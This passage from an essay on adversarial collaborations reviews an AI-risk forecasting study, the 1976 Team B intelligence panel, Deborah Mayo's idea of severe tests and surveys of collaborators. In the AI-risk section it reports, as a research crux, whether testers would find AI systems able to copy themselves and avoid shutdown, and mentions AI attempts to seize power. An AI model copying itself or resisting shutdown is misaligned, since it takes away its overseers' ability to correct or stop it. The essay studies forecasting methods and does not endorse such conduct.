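| Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the start, the median sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 to reach the median concerned estimate. By the end, the required ratio was about 208. Nearly all of the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, and many participants did not credit their changes to the arguments they had heard.

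The table shows that the two groups agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive, but disagreed about how quickly it would then far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

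Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

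This is partly because a finding ten times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe would raise a sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to only 1.2%. The two groups also tended to find different questions informative, so an answer that changed one group's estimate would often not change the other's. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and actual attempts by AI to seize power.

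The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. A disagreement about which precedent applies is hard to turn into a forecast for 2030. The collaboration identified the source of the dispute quite precisely, but had no joint test that could resolve it within eight weeks.

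### Team B

A rival team can also work without any agreed test. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, allowed panels of outsiders to assess Soviet forces using the same secret files as the government's own analysts. President Ford's intelligence advisers had pressed for this because they thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. They had some reason to think so, since estimates in the 1960s of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build had been too low.

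The best-known panel, Team B, examined Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. According to its report, the organisers deliberately chose members who took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. A Senate committee later objected that the panel represented only part of the range of expert opinion. Nobody assembled a third team to argue that the official estimates were too high.

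Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The arms-control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the declassified report, puts the actual number at 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have secretly deployed a system that could. Secrecy could explain the lack of evidence, but finding nothing is at least as probable if no such system exists, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the system is at most 1.

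In 1989 a CIA review found that the official estimates had themselves exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On that question, the organisers had chosen critics who pushed the estimates in the wrong direction. Pipes defended the panel by saying that its main subject was Soviet intentions. He thought the agency's analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as American leaders did, and counts of bombers do not show whether he was right.

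The two teams could have tested part of their dispute by writing down how many Backfires they expected in each of the next eight years, with probabilities, and agreeing what a large miss would imply about their methods. Instead, policymakers received two rival accounts and could choose the one that suited them.

### What makes an agreed test severe

Agreeing on a test is of little use if a false theory would probably pass it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the data fit the claim and the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. In her 2025 essay *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, she agrees with Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams that adversaries help because each side is strongly motivated to test the other's predictions severely. Practices such as publishing the analysis plan in advance make it harder to rescue a favoured hypothesis, but they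 do not require anyone on the team to look for ways it could fail.

Mayo contrasts severity with a comparison of likelihoods. The illness case shows the difference. Suppose an analyst compares the town with the rest of the country on 20 illnesses and reports the only one that is unusually common. A harmful factory would produce such an excess 80% of the time and chance would produce it 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio seems to be 0.80/0.05 = 16. But with a harmless factory, the chance of at least one false excess among 20 independent comparisons is

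1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The report that some illness is unusually common is therefore at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as probable if the factory is harmful as if it is harmless. Someone who knows about all 20 comparisons can correct the likelihood ratio, but a reader may see only the comparison that the analyst chose to report. An opponent who helps to design the study can insist on naming one illness beforehand.

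Some statisticians who work with likelihoods and prior odds say they can provide severe tests without calculating how often a procedure would mislead. Mayo disagrees, and has invited three of them to an adversarial collaboration on that question.

The same standard applies to the Cogitate results. A theory could pass the second test if activity followed the predicted pattern for any one of three features of a picture: its category, identity or direction. If a false theory had an independent 30% chance of success on each feature (an invented figure), it would pass 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Passing such a lenient test is therefore weak support for a theory, while failing it is a serious problem. Ferrante and colleagues likewise gave more weight to failed predictions than to successful ones.

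### Objections and replies

Rivals may be unable to find a test that matters to both of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a compromise that is peripheral to all the theories. Some theories then need extra assumptions to predict anything, and their supporters have little confidence in the prediction.

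When one theory predicts a result more confidently than its rival does, the result's absence can be much stronger evidence than its occurrence. Suppose one theory gives a result a probability of 95% and its rival gives it 45%. If the result occurs, it favours the first theory by only about 2 to 1. If it does not, the evidence favours the rival by 11 to 1 (55% against 5%). The experiment could therefore weaken the first theory much more than the rival. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from the same collaboration, acknowledges that its experiment will reveal most about integrated information theory, and describes a plan to combine several experiments in a Bayesian analysis.

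Losers can also reinterpret the result. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that scientists normally revise their theories in light of new evidence, so a project that takes years and costs millions may not eliminate any theory. The field also has more than two dozen theories, too many to test a few at a time.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 scholars who took part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Two of the researchers, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, founded a project to organise such collaborations. About 34% of respondents said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Five thought their opponent had not changed enough. Nobody said the results supported the opponent's view more than their own.

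Some of the 29 were presumably on the losing side, unless every project ended in a draw or only winners replied. Isch and colleagues concede that participants may still interpret results in their own favor under these rules. But they argue that many theories in social science hold in some circumstances and not in others, so a collaboration can succeed by identifying those circumstances, as Hertwig and Kahneman partly did. This argument works better for theories about general tendencies than for claims about single events, such as whether a virus came from a laboratory, which are either true or false. Isch and colleagues also recommend recording beliefs in more detail beforehand, which would make it harder to deny a defeat.

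The third objection is that willing participants are unrepresentative. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, Clark and Chris Ferguson discuss it with fellow psychologist Lee Jussim. Ferguson has found that the method works best among people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. In many fields, he says, the rivals have spent years trying to destroy each other, and journals reward humiliating exchanges. Jussim replies that this is a practical difficulty, not an argument against the method in principle. Clark wants journals, employers and funders to reward researchers who take part.

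Isch and colleagues suggest that if a theory's main supporter refuses to take part, organisers could recruit a more distant colleague who shares the view but has less to lose. This would let organisers test more disputes, though the main supporter might then reject the result.

Jussim also rejects Kahneman's opinion that ordinary controversy is a waste of effort. Some errors lie in definitions or reasoning, and no new experiment would correct them. Pekar and colleagues made such an error in their calculation about the origin of COVID-19. Correcting it required a critic to check their work, which the critic could do without their consent.

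### The missing comparison group

Isch and colleagues surveyed participants in adversarial collaborations. Most rated that work above their other research, none rated it lower, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. But the survey had no independent measure of quality, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

The individual cases also lack comparisons that would isolate the effect of involving opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute had no group that studied AI risk for eight weeks without meeting an opponent, so the concerned group's estimates might have fallen by five points anyway. A neutral team might also have thought of removing the filler from the Linda experiment. Team B was a single panel whose organisers picked its members for their pessimism, so its errors do not show that rival teams generally make intelligence analysis worse.

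In the more recent *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI language models to list the points on which two camps disagreed and to draft experiments. The camps disputed whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when those faces also belong to a minority in their own community. Two experiments found that they do, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study did not compare this procedure with a collaboration without AI or with any other way of resolving a dispute, so it also leaves open whether the camps would have converged just as much after reading the same results from a neutral team.

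The most direct evidence that opponents improve a study comes from the three arbiters surveyed by Isch and colleagues. They could see what each team would have done alone, and reported that different teams would have made choices leading to confident but contradictory results. This is a reason to let both sides influence the design, but we can't tell from three people's impressions how much accuracy doing so adds.

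A proper comparison would use many disputes that larger studies or later events were likely to resolve. Organisers would randomly assign each dispute to an adversarial collaboration, a neutral team or the usual exchange of papers, give all three the same time and money, and then check which conclusions held up. They would also have to count collaborations that broke down, such as one Isch and colleagues found, in which the collaborators gave up on a joint paper and published separately.
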